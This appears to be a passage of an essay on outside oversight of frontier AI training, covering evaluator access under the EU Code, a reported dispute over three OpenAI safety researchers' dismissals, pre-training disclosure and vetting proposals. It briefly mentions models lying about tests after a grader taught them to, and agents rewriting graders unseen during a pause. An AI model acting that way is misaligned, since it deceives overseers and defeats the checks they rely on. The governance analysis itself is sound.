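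The European Commission's Code gives evaluators firmer rights, but only once a model is on the market. A company that signs must generally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and its disclosure procedure cannot normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with this access might notice that a model lies about its tests, but would need the training records to find out that a grader taught it to lie, and this part of the Code does not grant access to those records.

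### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

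The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

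Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what the job seems to require. Either way, other employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's next question, and an evaluator on a short visit may leave before getting an answer.

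The law does little to protect employees who brief outside evaluators. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to act, but its list does not include outside evaluators. The EU Code bars retaliation against evaluators, but that provision does not cover the employees who brief them. A company could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, which records staff may show and whom they should ask when unsure. The evaluator should have a copy of the agreement and be able to say publicly if the company narrows it during the review.

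### What to share before training

If outsiders are to have any influence over a training run, they need to know about it before it starts. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did so, and to share what they could not publish with trusted parties such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what that might mean in practice. The paper lists eight kinds of information:

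- when training should start and end
- how much computing power it should take
- what is in the pretraining data, and how the company guards against poisoned data
- how capable the model should be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during the run
- where the computing clusters are, who owns them, and how much power they have
- how the company protects the run from theft and sabotage
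- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

The official who receives the declaration can check several of these items against one another. Suppose a company declares a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips over 90 days. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster could do roughly 3 × 10^26 in that time. The official can then ask what the other two-thirds of the capacity is for, which nobody outside the company would have known to ask without the declaration. The explanation may be ordinary, such as use by customers.

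Belfield proposes disclosing some items in two versions. A company might tell the public only that it considers its security good enough to meet its commitments, but tell the government the actual level of protection. For most of the other items, the paper describes the public benefit and the commercial cost without deciding which outweighs the other. That is reasonable for a short paper meant to start a discussion, but companies and governments will disagree most about those items.

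For successor models, the list's eight items omit which existing models wrote the data, built the environments or will do the grading. A ninth item could name those models, their known faults and the person who approved each use. A company with decent provenance records could produce this in an afternoon, and a blank entry from a company without them would also be informative.

### Who might give permission

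Mandatory vetting would go further than sharing information, which only gives notice, because a government body or an auditor it trusts would have to agree before a run or a release. California nearly adopted a weaker version in SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53. The bill would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol and the means to shut a model down before they began training it, but it did not require anyone outside the company to approve the run. The governor vetoed it in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.

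A vetting body could not approve every material contribution, but it could handle the largest training runs. If five companies each started four such runs a year, and each run took five reviewers two weeks, the reviews would take 200 reviewer-weeks a year, which fewer than five full-time staff could cover. The body would struggle to find people who can assess a grader and do not already work for the companies.

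The shared thresholds that OpenAI proposed in late 2026 would instead hold all developers to the same limits, which addresses the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway. But unless someone outside the company decides whether it has passed, each developer would still be approving its own work, though in shared terms. The proposal could be combined with vetting, since Pachocki is open to outside enforcement.

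Anthropic has called for a way to pause that others can verify. Without verification, a company that pauses can only hope that its competitors have done the same. The largest training runs are fairly easy to check, since a huge cluster is hard to hide and uses a great deal of electricity. Small runs are harder to check because an agent can rewrite a grader on a handful of chips. Much of the preparation for the next model could therefore continue during a pause that looks complete from outside.

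*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes giving developers an incentive instead of subjecting them to a veto. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Private certifiers could probably hire experts and update their standards faster than an agency. But they would also compete for clients, which rewards leniency unless the government watches them closely. The incentive also suits successor models poorly, because a company worried about lawsuits over misuse has reason to prove that its released models are well guarded, but little extra reason to prove that one model has not corrupted the next.

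### Cost, secrecy and competition

The weakest of the common objections is that the paperwork costs too much. Belfield points out that companies already know when, where and how they will train, so writing it down costs little compared with the run. Waiting for an answer costs more. If 100,000 chips at $3 an hour stood idle during a two-week review, the company would lose about $100 million. In practice, though, it would give the chips other work, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra, and it could submit the paperwork while still preparing the run.

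A stronger objection to outside review is that a full account of a training run would reveal a great deal to rivals about a developer's methods and release dates, and would show thieves where to look. The usual answer is to show the sensitive parts only to a government or a vetted reviewer. This works, but the public then has to trust the reviewer's summary, and the more the company redacts, the more the public relies on that summary. Reviewers also become targets for theft. A small organisation that holds the training plans of several leading developers would need security to match theirs, which few evaluators could afford.

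A rule in one country may give the lead to developers elsewhere, which is the argument Anthropic gave for no longer promising to hold back alone. But the same argument favours a rule that binds every developer in that country over a promise that binds one company. On competition law, Belfield expects no trouble when companies give information to the public or a government rather than to a private circle of rivals. An agreement among competitors to delay their products is legally riskier, and they would be safer if a government set the limit.
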